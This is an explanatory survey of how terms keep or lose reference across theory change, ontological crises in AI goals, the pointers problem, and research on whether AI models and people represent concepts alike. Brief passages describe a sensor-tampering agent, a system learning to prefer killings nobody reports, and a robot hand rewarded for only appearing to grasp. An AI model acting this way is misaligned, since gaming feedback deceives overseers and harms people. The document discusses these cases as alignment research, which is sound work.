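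Newton could not have noticed the difference between rest mass and relativistic mass, which is only about five parts in a billion even at the Earth's orbital speed. His definition does little to settle which one he meant. *The Most Famous Equation* (2013) notes that he defined mass as a quantity of matter that "arises from its density and volume jointly". This may suggest rest mass, since pushing a body doesn't seem to add matter to it. But density is ordinarily defined as mass per unit of volume, so the definition presupposes mass, and Newton relied just as heavily on the connection between mass and momentum.

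In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field argued that Newton's word "mass" referred indeterminately to both relativistic mass and rest mass or, in his terms, "partially denoted" each. Because the word was still connected to real quantities, we can evaluate what Newton said by reading "mass" as each quantity in turn. A sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

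A body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1 / √(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25 kg. Its momentum is 0.75 if we measure speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

| Newtonian sentence | "Mass" as rest mass | "Mass" as relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Its momentum is its mass times its velocity | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6: false | 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75: true | Neither |
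| (b) It would have the same mass at rest | 1 and 1: true | 1.25 and 1: false | Neither |
| (a) and (b) together | False | False | False |
| An identical body moving beside it has the same mass | True | True | True |

Newton's theory as a whole comes out false because it includes both (a) and (b), although neither is false by itself. This result, which some people will find odd, fits the history quite well. Einstein showed that (a) and (b) could not both be kept, and physicists then had some choice about which to give up.

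Cases like this may be rare. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, agrees that nothing seems to decide which assumptions of a theory help define its terms. He thinks this is usually harmless, because a term normally refers to the same thing whichever assumptions we choose. "Mass" is an exception. If (a) is part of the definition, the word refers to relativistic mass. If (b) is, it refers to rest mass, and if both are, it refers to nothing.

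### Incommensurable theories

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn drew a more drastic conclusion from the same example in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Textbooks derive Newton's laws from Einstein's by considering only low speeds. Kuhn objected that the symbols in the resulting equations still stand for Einstein's quantities, so the equations merely look like Newton's. He called such theories incommensurable, meaning roughly that we could not translate both into a common language without loss.

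The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common unit of length, though the diagonal is longer. *Meta-Incommensurability* points out that we can still compare incommensurable theories, for instance by how well they predict clearly defined phenomena. It also notes that Kuhn vigorously rejected the charge of relativism.

Kuukkanen (2010) observes in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference* that philosophers often take the causal theory of reference to have solved Kuhn's problem. If samples and chains of speakers fix what a word refers to, people can revise all their beliefs about a substance and still be talking about it. Raatikainen describes the resulting proposal that two theories are comparable if their terms have the same reference, even if the meanings have changed. Richard Boyd and Michael Devitt accepted this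 proposal, but many philosophers of science did not.

Kuhn disputed Putnam's favourite example, water. In *Possible Worlds in History of Science* (1989), he argued that chemists in 1750 took being liquid to be essential to water, so their word was not true of ice or steam, whereas "H2O" is true of all three. On his account, chemists changed what "water" applied to a few decades later, along with what several connected terms applied to. An externalist can answer that the earlier chemists were wrong about ice, as Archimedes might have been wrong about a piece of metal. But that answer depends on whether they intended "water" to apply to the same substance after it froze or boiled.

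### Phlogiston

An account of how terms keep their reference when theories change must also allow for scientific terms that never referred to anything. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that a burning body releases a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier argued that it instead takes up oxygen from the air. If a term referred to whatever is responsible for the effects it was introduced to explain, "phlogiston" would have referred to oxygen all along. Hardly anyone accepts this, since phlogiston was supposed to leave the burning body and oxygen enters it. To avoid this result, a causal theorist has to require that the referent fit part of the chemists' description, so their model again helps to fix reference.

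Some of the old vocabulary did sometimes refer to something real. Joseph Priestley collected a gas by heating mercury oxide and called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without its phlogiston. Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that Priestley sometimes referred to oxygen with this phrase, as when he described what it was like to breathe the gas. When he used it to mean air with phlogiston removed, it referred to nothing. The reference of a single expression could therefore vary from one remark to the next.

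Conceptual role semantics can account for empty concepts, since PHLOGISTON had a role in chemists' reasoning whether or not phlogiston existed. Lavoisier reasoned differently from those chemists, yet he still denied that phlogiston exists. He must have been able to learn the concept's old role and use it to state his denial, which suggests that adopting a new theory need not destroy the old concept.

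### Aeroplanes and birds

The philosopher Mark Wilson argued in 1982 that past usage may fail to settle how a word applies to new cases. His example is best known from Jackman's (1999) version in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*. In it, the Druids live on an isolated island where birds are the only things that fly. They call birds "aves" and believe that aves are living things and that nothing else can fly.

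One day an aeroplane arrives. If a Druid first sees it in the air, she naturally calls it an ave, and when it lands she concludes that not all aves are alive. If she first sees it on the ground, she just as naturally denies that it is an ave, and when it takes off she concludes that things other than aves can fly. Either practice could spread through the island, and in neither case would the Druids think they had changed what they meant.

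This is awkward for the view that a thinker's own verdicts fix content, because the verdict depends on the order in which she learns the facts. It is also awkward for a causal account, because every sample of an ave was both a bird and a flying thing. Lewis could say that "ave" always meant bird because birds are the more natural group. Druids who called the aeroplane an ave would then have been mistaken, though nothing in their practice would show it.

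Joseph LaPorte, by contrast, holds that words like this have open texture, so later speakers make their meaning more precise rather than simply discovering it. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña explain that open texture differs from ordinary vagueness, because the island had no borderline aves and no Druid hesitates over how to classify the aeroplane. Jackman goes further, arguing that a word's later history helps determine what it was true of earlier, so if the Druids end up excluding aeroplanes, an earlier speaker who called one an ave was wrong. On this view, what someone means today can depend on whether she happens to see an aeroplane in the air or on the ground tomorrow.

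Field's method gives a less surprising answer. Before the aeroplane arrives, "ave" partially denotes birds and partially denotes flying things. "That ave has a nest", said of a nesting bird, is true whichever of the two "ave" is taken to denote. "No ave has an engine" is already neither true nor false, because it is true of birds but false of flying things, which include aeroplanes elsewhere in the world.

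### Did "fish" change its meaning?

Mark Sainsbury's dilemma about *Maurice v. Judd* assumed that "fish" has either kept its 1818 meaning or changed it. The Druid case suggests a third possibility, that the word's meaning was still unsettled in 1818. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña think this could help explain why the verdict now looks like a mistake, because once a practice has settled, people look back as if it had been the only correct one. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the aeroplane was new to the Druids, whereas English speakers had long called whales fish.

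The set of things a word is true of can also change while its meaning stays the same. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña borrow an example from the philosopher John Perry, who points out that species go on and off the list of endangered species without changing what "endangered species" means. They suggest that the everyday word "fish" may always have been connected with animals that people use as food and raw material. People used whales this way in 1818, and most no longer do. Attitudes alone could not have stopped whales from counting as fish, since vegetarians would not succeed in excluding salmon. The change was possible because zoologists had already classified whales as something else.

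If this is right, the jurors and their modern critics may have meant the same thing by "fish" and both spoken truly, much as two people can truly say "it is raining" and "it is not raining" on different days. But then they still don't have the real disagreement Sainsbury was looking for. William Whewell, whom Phillips quotes, wrote in 1840 that we must not call whales fish when discussing their anatomy, but may do so in anything to do with the whale fishery, including its laws.

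### An agent whose goal uses old categories

An agent may have to act on a goal before anyone has settled what the goal's terms refer to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an artificial agent whose programmers stated its goal in terms of its first model of the world. Suppose the goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which the model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, the goal may no longer determine which situations are better. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

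Programmers could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of sensor readings, which both models share. De Blanc rejects this because people want the agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal depended only on its readings might tamper with them.

His own method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. It assigns each new state a set of probabilities over the old states, and then gives the new state the average value of those old states. To choose the probabilities, a program looks for a pair of mappings, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other:

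1. Translate a state of the new model into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict the effect of an action.
3. Translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and also compare what the two models predict the sensors will show.

The program searches for the mappings with the lowest total mismatch. This resembles matching Joan's concepts with John's, except that the shared actions and sensor readings serve as anchors.

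In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, A to D. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand in D, at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best mapping the program found (rounded) and the resulting values for the original goal and for a different goal, standing in B.

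| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old counterpart** | A | B | B or C, about 50% each | C | D |
| **Value if the goal was D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Value if the goal was B** | 0 | 1 | about 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The original goal carries over well, but the goal of standing in B does not. The agent would count the middle cell as half a success, and nothing in either model shows that the agent's programmers would agree. The search also found several different solutions, and the table gives the best from ten runs. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

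Even the success with D assumes that the programmers cared about D as the right-hand end. In the old corridor, D was also three steps from the left-hand end. In the new one, the right-hand end is cell 5, and the cell three steps from the left-hand end is cell 4. De Blanc's method chooses cell 5 because the sensors give the same reading there as in D. If the programmers had chosen D because a charger stood three steps from the left wall, they would want cell 4. As with "mass" and "ave", two descriptions that always applied to the same thing now apply to different things.

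### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) raises a similar difficulty for an AI system trying to help a person. People mostly care about things like trees and other people's happiness, which are latent variables in their models of the world. They care about the actual values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Someone who wants a missing friend to be happy does not merely want to believe that he is.

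Suppose the system shows people pictures of possible futures and asks them to rank the futures. They will give a low rank to futures in which the news shows mass graves, but they can't object to killings that the pictures leave out, so the system may learn to prefer killings that nobody reports. To avoid this, it has to aim at what the variables in people's models stand for. Wentworth's problem is to say which things in the world, or in the system's own model, correspond to those variables.

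When a better model replaces the one behind a concept, sometimes nothing fixes the concept's content. For example, a person may want ghosts to be really happy, not just apparently happy. An AI system trying to fulfill her wish will make bad predictions if it uses her model, but in a better model without ghosts, the wish may not be defined. Wentworth is more hopeful about trees, because even an alien could notice that examining one tree provides information about others. His later theorem with Lorell guarantees that natural latents carry over from one model to another, but only where the two models make the same predictions, as Newton's and Einstein's very nearly do at low speeds.

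Human values may be a harder case than trees. The forum post *A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly discussing gases, coins and dogs but rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. One commenter proposes honesty as a test. We don't usually call someone dishonest for setting an ant trap, although it deceives the ants, perhaps because we don't regard ants as creatures we communicate with. The commenter worries that a far more intelligent system might think of people in the same way. Our use of "honest" has developed among agents of roughly equal ability, so it may be no better suited to this case than "ave" was to aeroplanes.

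*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) treats part of the problem mathematically. It assumes that a person values a course of events by weighting each of its features by how much she likes it, then adding the results. Her feedback depends on which features she believes are present. In an experiment the paper cites, people watching a video sometimes rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system with an accurate model of their beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to the hand's actual position.

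The system's model can do without the person's own features if each of them is a weighted sum of the system's features, the same weighting reproduces her beliefs about what she observes, and her feedback covers enough cases. For example, if her TIDY is the sum of the system's FLOOR CLEAR and SHELVES IN ORDER, and she values each unit of tidiness at 3, the system can value each unit of its two features at 3. However, Lang and Forré assume that every course of events contains a definite amount of each of her features, whether or not she could work it out. This assumption is in doubt for concepts like "brave" and "honest".

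Hu instead starts from the fact that concepts split, merge and change their boundaries, as when astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet. In his theory, a learner assigns each new piece of experience to the existing concept that allows the shortest description of it. This is a definite rule for extending concepts, but because the process works by a series of small improvements, the same experiences might still lead to different boundaries if they came in a different order.

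### What to do when nothing fits exactly

Suppose the designers of a patrol boat tell it to keep fish away from a turbine. It learned "fish" from salmon and sharks, and its old model put all finned sea animals in one category. Its new model separates whales from the rest. Each theory of content gives it different advice:

| What fixes content | What the boat should do about whales |
|---|---|
| The nature of the original samples | Find out what salmon and sharks have in common, and see whether whales share it |
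| Other people's usage | Ask how the designers, or the experts they rely on, use "fish" |
| The concept's role in the old model | Accept that the old concept is gone, and adopt the new one with the most similar role |
| The thinker's considered verdicts | Work out what it would have concluded with its old concept if it had known the new facts |
| What the category was selected or trained to do | Include whales if keeping them away is part of what made the category successful |
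| Naturalness | Choose the most natural category that fits the old use well enough |

Much of this advice is less definite than it looks. A boat that looks for shared descent among its samples will protect whales and human swimmers as well as fish, because a category of fish defined by descent includes mammals. The boat's considered judgment about whales may depend on whether it first learns that they have lungs or that they live in the sea. Asking the designers works only if they have a settled view.

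If their instruction partially denotes several categories, it at least covers salmon, which belong to all of them. Papineau thinks that in such cases people need to refine the term, and here that means the designers have to decide something their earlier words left open. Until they do, the boat could keep away every animal that counts as a fish under any reasonable candidate category, provided that this has few drawbacks.

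That kind of compromise isn't possible for ghosts, because nothing exists that the concept could refer to. A causal theorist would have to say that the wish for ghosts to be happy is about nothing. A role theorist can ask what the wish was connected with in the person's thinking. If she wanted her grandparents' ghosts to be at peace, she might decide, once she stops believing in ghosts, that she still wants someone to look after her grandparents' graves.

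## Whether separately trained AI models and people represent things alike

Every good model of the world, human or artificial, might end up with much the same categories. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes something close to this for AI, namely that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside it. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks that learn from either would be recovering the things that cast them.

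Two pictures or sentences are similar for a network if it gives them similar vectors, or lists of numbers. Representational similarity measures how similarly two systems arrange the same items, for example whether they place the same ones close together. Researchers measuring this for pictures and captions know from the start which caption belongs to which picture, unlike in the blind matching experiments.

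### The argument from one-to-one observation

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a model is trained on, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and they seem to tend more strongly towards simple solutions.

They add a mathematical argument about an idealised world:

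1. The world is a sequence of separate events.
2. Each kind of data shows every event in exactly one way, and never shows two different events in the same way.
3. A network learns which observations tend to occur close together. It makes the vectors of two observations similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance would predict.
4. Swapping pictures for words one to one doesn't change how often things occur together. So a network trained on pictures and a network trained on words end up with the same pattern of similarities.

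Suppose cod and nets each appear in 10% of the scenes at a harbour. By chance, they would appear together in 1% of scenes, but they appear together in 4%, four times as often. The vision network then learns a similarity for the pair of log₂ 4 = 2, plus a constant. If people write "cod" and "net" exactly when cod and nets appear, the words also occur together four times as often as chance predicts, so the language network learns the same number.

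Real data do not meet the second condition. One picture can have many captions, and touch reveals an object's shape but not its colour. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that two networks can match only as far as their data contain the same information. They also note that an "event" could be any variable that indexes the observations, with no further physical meaning. The argument therefore shows that networks agree when the statistics of their data match, but not that the shared pattern follows the world's own categories.

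### Counting shared neighbours

To compare real networks, Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they found the *k* nearest pictures according to the vision model and the *k* nearest captions according to the language model. They scored each pair of models by the average proportion of these neighbours that the two models had in common.

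Here is an invented example with five animals and *k* = 2, in which each model places the animals along a line:

| | Cod | Salmon | Whale | Cow | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position in the vision model** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| **Two nearest** | Salmon, whale | Cod, whale | Salmon, cod | Horse, whale | Cow, whale |
| **Position in the language model** | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| **Two nearest** | Salmon, whale | Cod, whale | Cow, horse | Whale, horse | Cow, whale |
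| **Proportion in common** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The score is 4/5 = 0.8, but two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average because each animal has only four possible neighbours. With *k* = 4, any two models would score 1.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 items and *k* = 10. Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 of the ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major unexplained differences.

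### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that many measures of similarity give large networks higher scores even when there is no real similarity. When vectors have thousands of entries and there are only about a thousand items, some unrelated patterns line up by accident. Depth also raises scores, because each layer has its own vectors and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 24 layers each offer 576 pairs, while two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to produce a match by chance.

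Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the pictures and repeating the whole comparison many times. They set the new zero at the score that only 5% of these shuffled comparisons exceeded, and left perfect similarity at 1. For example, if the real score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

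Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models. One popular global measure, linear CKA, compares all the similarities among the items at once. Its scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before calibration but only 0.45 afterwards, and they no longer rose systematically with model size. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree about which items are close to which, but not about the distances between them. They called this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

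### Fifteen million pictures

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, April 2026) argues that these neighbourhoods are not really local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 make up about 1% of the collection. In a collection that small, the nearest item to a photograph of a car may be another car only because there is nothing closer. Among millions of items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

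To test this, they kept the original 1,024 items as queries and looked for neighbours in larger collections. With *k* = 10, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. With *k* = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so having more items does not fully explain the fall. When the neighbourhood was always 1% of the collection, the score for the vision and language models stayed about the same.

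Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models represent broad categories similarly but organise the details differently. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing information cannot fully explain the differences. They borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it, and suggest that the two kinds of model have overlapping *Umwelten*.

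The contrast between broad agreement and detailed disagreement is probably too simple, because one of their results doesn't fit it well. When they compared how models ordered all the similarities in a large set of photographs, agreement between vision and language models was 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. Within single categories, where the distinctions are finest, it was 77% to 85%.

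### Links and lengths

Gröger and colleagues compared measures of local neighbours with global measures that depend on distances. In September, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that this comparison mixes up whether a measure is local or global with whether it counts only which items are related or also how far apart they are.

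They therefore built a global measure that ignores distance. For each model, it joins all the items into a single network with the smallest total length of links, and then it counts the links that two models share. In the five-animal example, both models link cod to salmon, salmon to whale, whale to cow and cow to horse, so they share all four links, even though the link from salmon to whale has a length of 2 in one model and 5 in the other.

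Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the calibrated scores for shared links and for shared neighbours both tended to rise with the models' ability. You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared relation if the two models disagreed about its length, after adjusting for each model's overall scale. A parameter *τ* controls how strict this is. The table shows how much of the original score remained:

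| *τ* | Credit if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbours: score remaining | Links: score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Under 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The low scores in the last row are expected, because even a 10% mismatch scores close to zero. The more important result is that the tendency for more capable models to match better also weakened as the distance requirement became stricter. This happened with both neighbours and links, so the main contrast is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. But You and colleagues used the same 1,024 items as the earlier studies, so they did not address Koepke and colleagues' point about larger collections.

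### Better captions

Koepke and colleagues had also found that newer language models no longer followed the original trend. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, abler models did not match vision models any better. In November, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced much of this to the captions. They compared 21 language models' results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with their neighbour scores against a vision model:

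| Captions | Correlation between MMLU results and similarity |
|---|---|
| Short synthetic captions (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Short, noisy captions from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Long, detailed captions written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same detailed captions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The trend held even when the captions were drastically shortened, so length alone doesn't explain it, and the captions' quality probably matters more. The correlation was 0.73 for a science test but not significant for mathematical word problems. That difference would make sense if the models share knowledge of what things are like, which matters less in arithmetic.

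With good captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned from matching pictures and captions. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data scored about 0.5. Herbst and colleagues also used samples of 1,024 items, so their higher scores do not show the fine-grained agreement between vision and language models that Koepke and colleagues found missing.

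The four studies support a limited form of convergence. Separately trained vision and language models agree far more than chance would predict about which things are related. When the captions are informative, more capable language models tend to agree more with vision models. But a vision model and a language model are less alike than two models of the same kind, and they agree much less about exact distances or about which of a million similar pictures is closest. None of the studies shows that vision and language models are approaching a single shared representation.

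### Shared structure without shared insight

Models of the same kind may be alike partly because engineers build them alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their average similarity on the CKA measure fell from 0.864 before training, when their parameters were still random, to 0.612 after it. Some of the initial similarity may be an artefact of the kind Gröger and colleagues identified, but untrained networks have learned nothing from data, so similarity alone is poor evidence that networks have learned something about the world.

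Ramidi and Scharp think that the debate runs together five claims:

1. Vectors from different languages and kinds of data have a common structure.
2. This common structure is growing.
3. It represents the world accurately.
4. Its accuracy is increasing.
5. It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

All the other claims depend on the first. The fourth and fifth also depend on the third, but neither depends on the second, because a shared structure could be accurate without growing. Ramidi and Scharp defend only the first claim. They reject the fifth, which they identify with the Platonic hypothesis, and take no position on the rest.

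One of their arguments against the fifth claim uses the example of dragons. The vector for the English word "dragon" is close to those for "serpent" and "monster". The vector for the Portuguese word "dragão" is close to those for the Portuguese words for the same things, and pictures of dragons presumably have similar neighbours. These representations share a structure even though there are no dragons for it to represent.

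Other words describe the world only in relation to us. If you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in water at room temperature, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. Philosophers call felt warmth a secondary quality because it depends partly on the perceiver. Models trained on text and models trained on pictures could represent such qualities identically without revealing anything fundamental about the world.

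The different kinds of data also have a common human source. Cameras record the narrow band of light that human eyes can see, audio equipment records the sounds that human ears can hear, and most texts are about things people experience. Ramidi and Scharp therefore attribute the shared structure to patterns in human experience, which show up in everything we write, photograph and record. They suggest testing this with simulated worlds whose real structure is known, or with data from other species.

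A defender of Huh and colleagues can reply that they never needed the fifth claim. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a more modest reading, on which models converge on the statistics of whatever generates their data. Dragons are not a counterexample to this reading, because storytellers and painters help generate the data. But then the structure that models share may reveal as much about storytellers as about nature. Suppose everyone who wrote captions counted whales as fish, as the jury did in 1818. Language models would presumably place whales near salmon, and vision models might do the same because the animals have similar shapes. An anatomist would have no reason to treat the models' agreement as evidence against her classification.

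### Odd ones out

One might expect at least the models that learn from human data to represent things as people do. One way to compare models with people is to present three objects and ask which is the odd one out. A public collection called THINGS contains 4.7 million such judgments by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

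In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2025) collected the same kind of judgments from two AI models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Ramidi and Scharp explain that the researchers then used the judgments to place the objects in 66-dimensional spaces, one for people and one for each model. Many of the models' dimensions had an obvious interpretation, such as being related to animals or having a fine-grained pattern. The models' spaces resembled the human one, as well as activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reports that models that handle pictures as well as text came closer to people's choices.

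No model could match everyone's choices, because people often disagree. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses the agreement between people to estimate that an ideal predictor would be right only about 68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Predictions from the internal vectors of LLaMA3-70B, a language model released in 2024, were less accurate than the ideal predictor would be.

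If a concept is a reusable element of thought, its relations to other concepts should look much the same whichever task someone uses it for. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested this with three tasks: listing features, picking the odd one out, and rating the similarity of pairs. People's answers to all three revealed much the same structure, but a language model's did not. The table shows how much of the variation in the distances between people's concepts the model's answers could account for:

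| Model's task | Human feature lists | Human odd-one-out choices | Human similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature lists** | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| **Odd-one-out choices** | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| **Similarity ratings** | 32% | 14% | 51% |

Someone who used only the first task would have concluded that the model's concepts were very similar to ours. Models have improved much since 2023, so the low figures may not apply to current ones. But a good match on one task, such as Du and colleagues' odd-one-out judgments, does not guarantee a good match on another.

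### Senses and movement

Language models can process text about smelling a rose or kicking a ball without doing either. In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of words with people's. The ratings matched well for features unrelated to the senses or movement, less well for sensory features, and worst for features involving movement. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (2025), Ciaccio and Rinaldi see such comparisons as a way to distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through their bodies. If a model trained only on text reproduces some feature of a human concept, language alone can in principle convey that feature.

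A failure is harder to draw conclusions from. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study by Wu and colleagues, in which extra training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance. The model may already have had much of the relevant information but not used it as people do when they give ratings, or the ratings may have supplied something that ordinary text lacks.

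### Robins and penguins

People see some members of a category as better examples than others. Most, for instance, think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in the internal vectors of more than 40 models, using psychologists' ratings from the 1970s for 1,049 items in 34 categories.

They first used a standard algorithm to sort each model's vectors into clusters, then compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models' best layers scored about 0.55. Model size mattered surprisingly little. One version of BERT, a 2018 language model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

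The models reproduced typicality less well. If a model's vectors reflected typicality, the vector for "robin" should be closer than the one for "penguin" to the vector for "bird". The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, though it reached 0.38 for BERT. This test measures how a model stores words, not how it would answer if asked which bird is more typical. Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' vectors, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

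They also measured how efficiently a set of categories summarises the items by adding two quantities, where a lower total means greater efficiency. The first is how many bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is. For eight items, this is 1 bit with two groups of four and 2 bits with four groups of two. The second is the average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group. Dividing the items into more, smaller groups raises the first quantity and lowers the second.

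The models' clusters had a lower total cost than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models favour compression, while human concepts keep apparently inefficient detail that helps with flexible reasoning. But the second cost uses distances between the models' own vectors, and the clustering algorithm is designed to find groups in which those distances are small. Human categories were therefore likely to do worse, so the result is weak evidence about what human concepts are for.

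Typicality may have little effect on which things the concept BIRD applies to (its extension), as with people's different ideas of a typical plant. The comparison with human categories is closer to a test of extension, and the models matched those categories only moderately.

### Training models to be more like people

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models also fail to reproduce the way people organise concepts from fine distinctions to broad ones. They trained one model to imitate human similarity judgments and used it to adjust others. The adjusted models matched people's judgments more closely, including on new tests at several levels of generality.

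The models also did better at a range of other tasks and with unfamiliar kinds of images. This gives some support to Huh and colleagues' idea that different learners will share a representation suited to many tasks. However, the models' representations became more like people's because the researchers showed them how people judge similarity, not because the models saw more of the world.

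## Whether a language model's words and internal states refer to the world

A language model might relate "whale", "salmon" and "cow" to one another exactly as people do, and its word "whale" might still not refer to whales. The case of Oscar and his twin suggests that something besides these matching relations would have to connect the model's words to the world.

Whether a model's words refer is a separate question from whether the model has concepts of its own. The word "whale" in a printed encyclopedia refers to whales, although the book has no concepts. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask only about the words and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything. Experts are divided on the broader question of whether a model trained only on text could understand language. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about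 half of language technology researchers agreed that it could, in a non-trivial sense.

### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains that they define form as the observable side of language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

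*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) retells a well-known thought experiment in which an octopus eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words correctly, but has no access to the things they talk about. If the octopus had to work out which object is a coconut, knowing which words tend to occur near "coconut" would not help, because it doesn't know what those words refer to either.

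Putnam argued that his word "elm" referred to elms even though he couldn't recognise one. So the fact that Bender and Koller's octopus can't recognise a coconut doesn't show that its words refer to nothing, unless we also assume that reference requires some ability the octopus lacks. Bender and Koller's conclusion is about what a system can learn, which Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish from whether its words refer.

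### No intentions, no meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a more direct argument:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have intentions and beliefs of this kind.
3. So the words they produce are meaningless.

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment, so they assume she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge her statement false. If so, her intention helped determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

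They extend this to words that are not ambiguous. The same marks could belong to any of infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker must determine which one she is using. She does not have to think about this explicitly. It is enough for her to have two concepts corresponding to "bat", one of which leads her to speak.

Their case against models starts with how a model processes text. It divides the text into tokens, which are frequent strings of characters and often not whole words, and turns each into a vector. "Bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. The same kind of network could learn from brain scans or proteins instead of text, and nothing in its vectors indicates which of the three they encode. Developers train a language model to predict tokens, so any implicit intentions it has would be about tokens.

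The point about "bat" holds only for the vector the model looks up first. Most language models then repeatedly adjust each vector using the surrounding words, so "bat" soon has different vectors in sentences about caves and about cricket. A vector that distinguishes the two meanings is not in itself an intention. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe implicit intentions as connections between internal representations and behaviour, and it is not obvious that a model could not have those.

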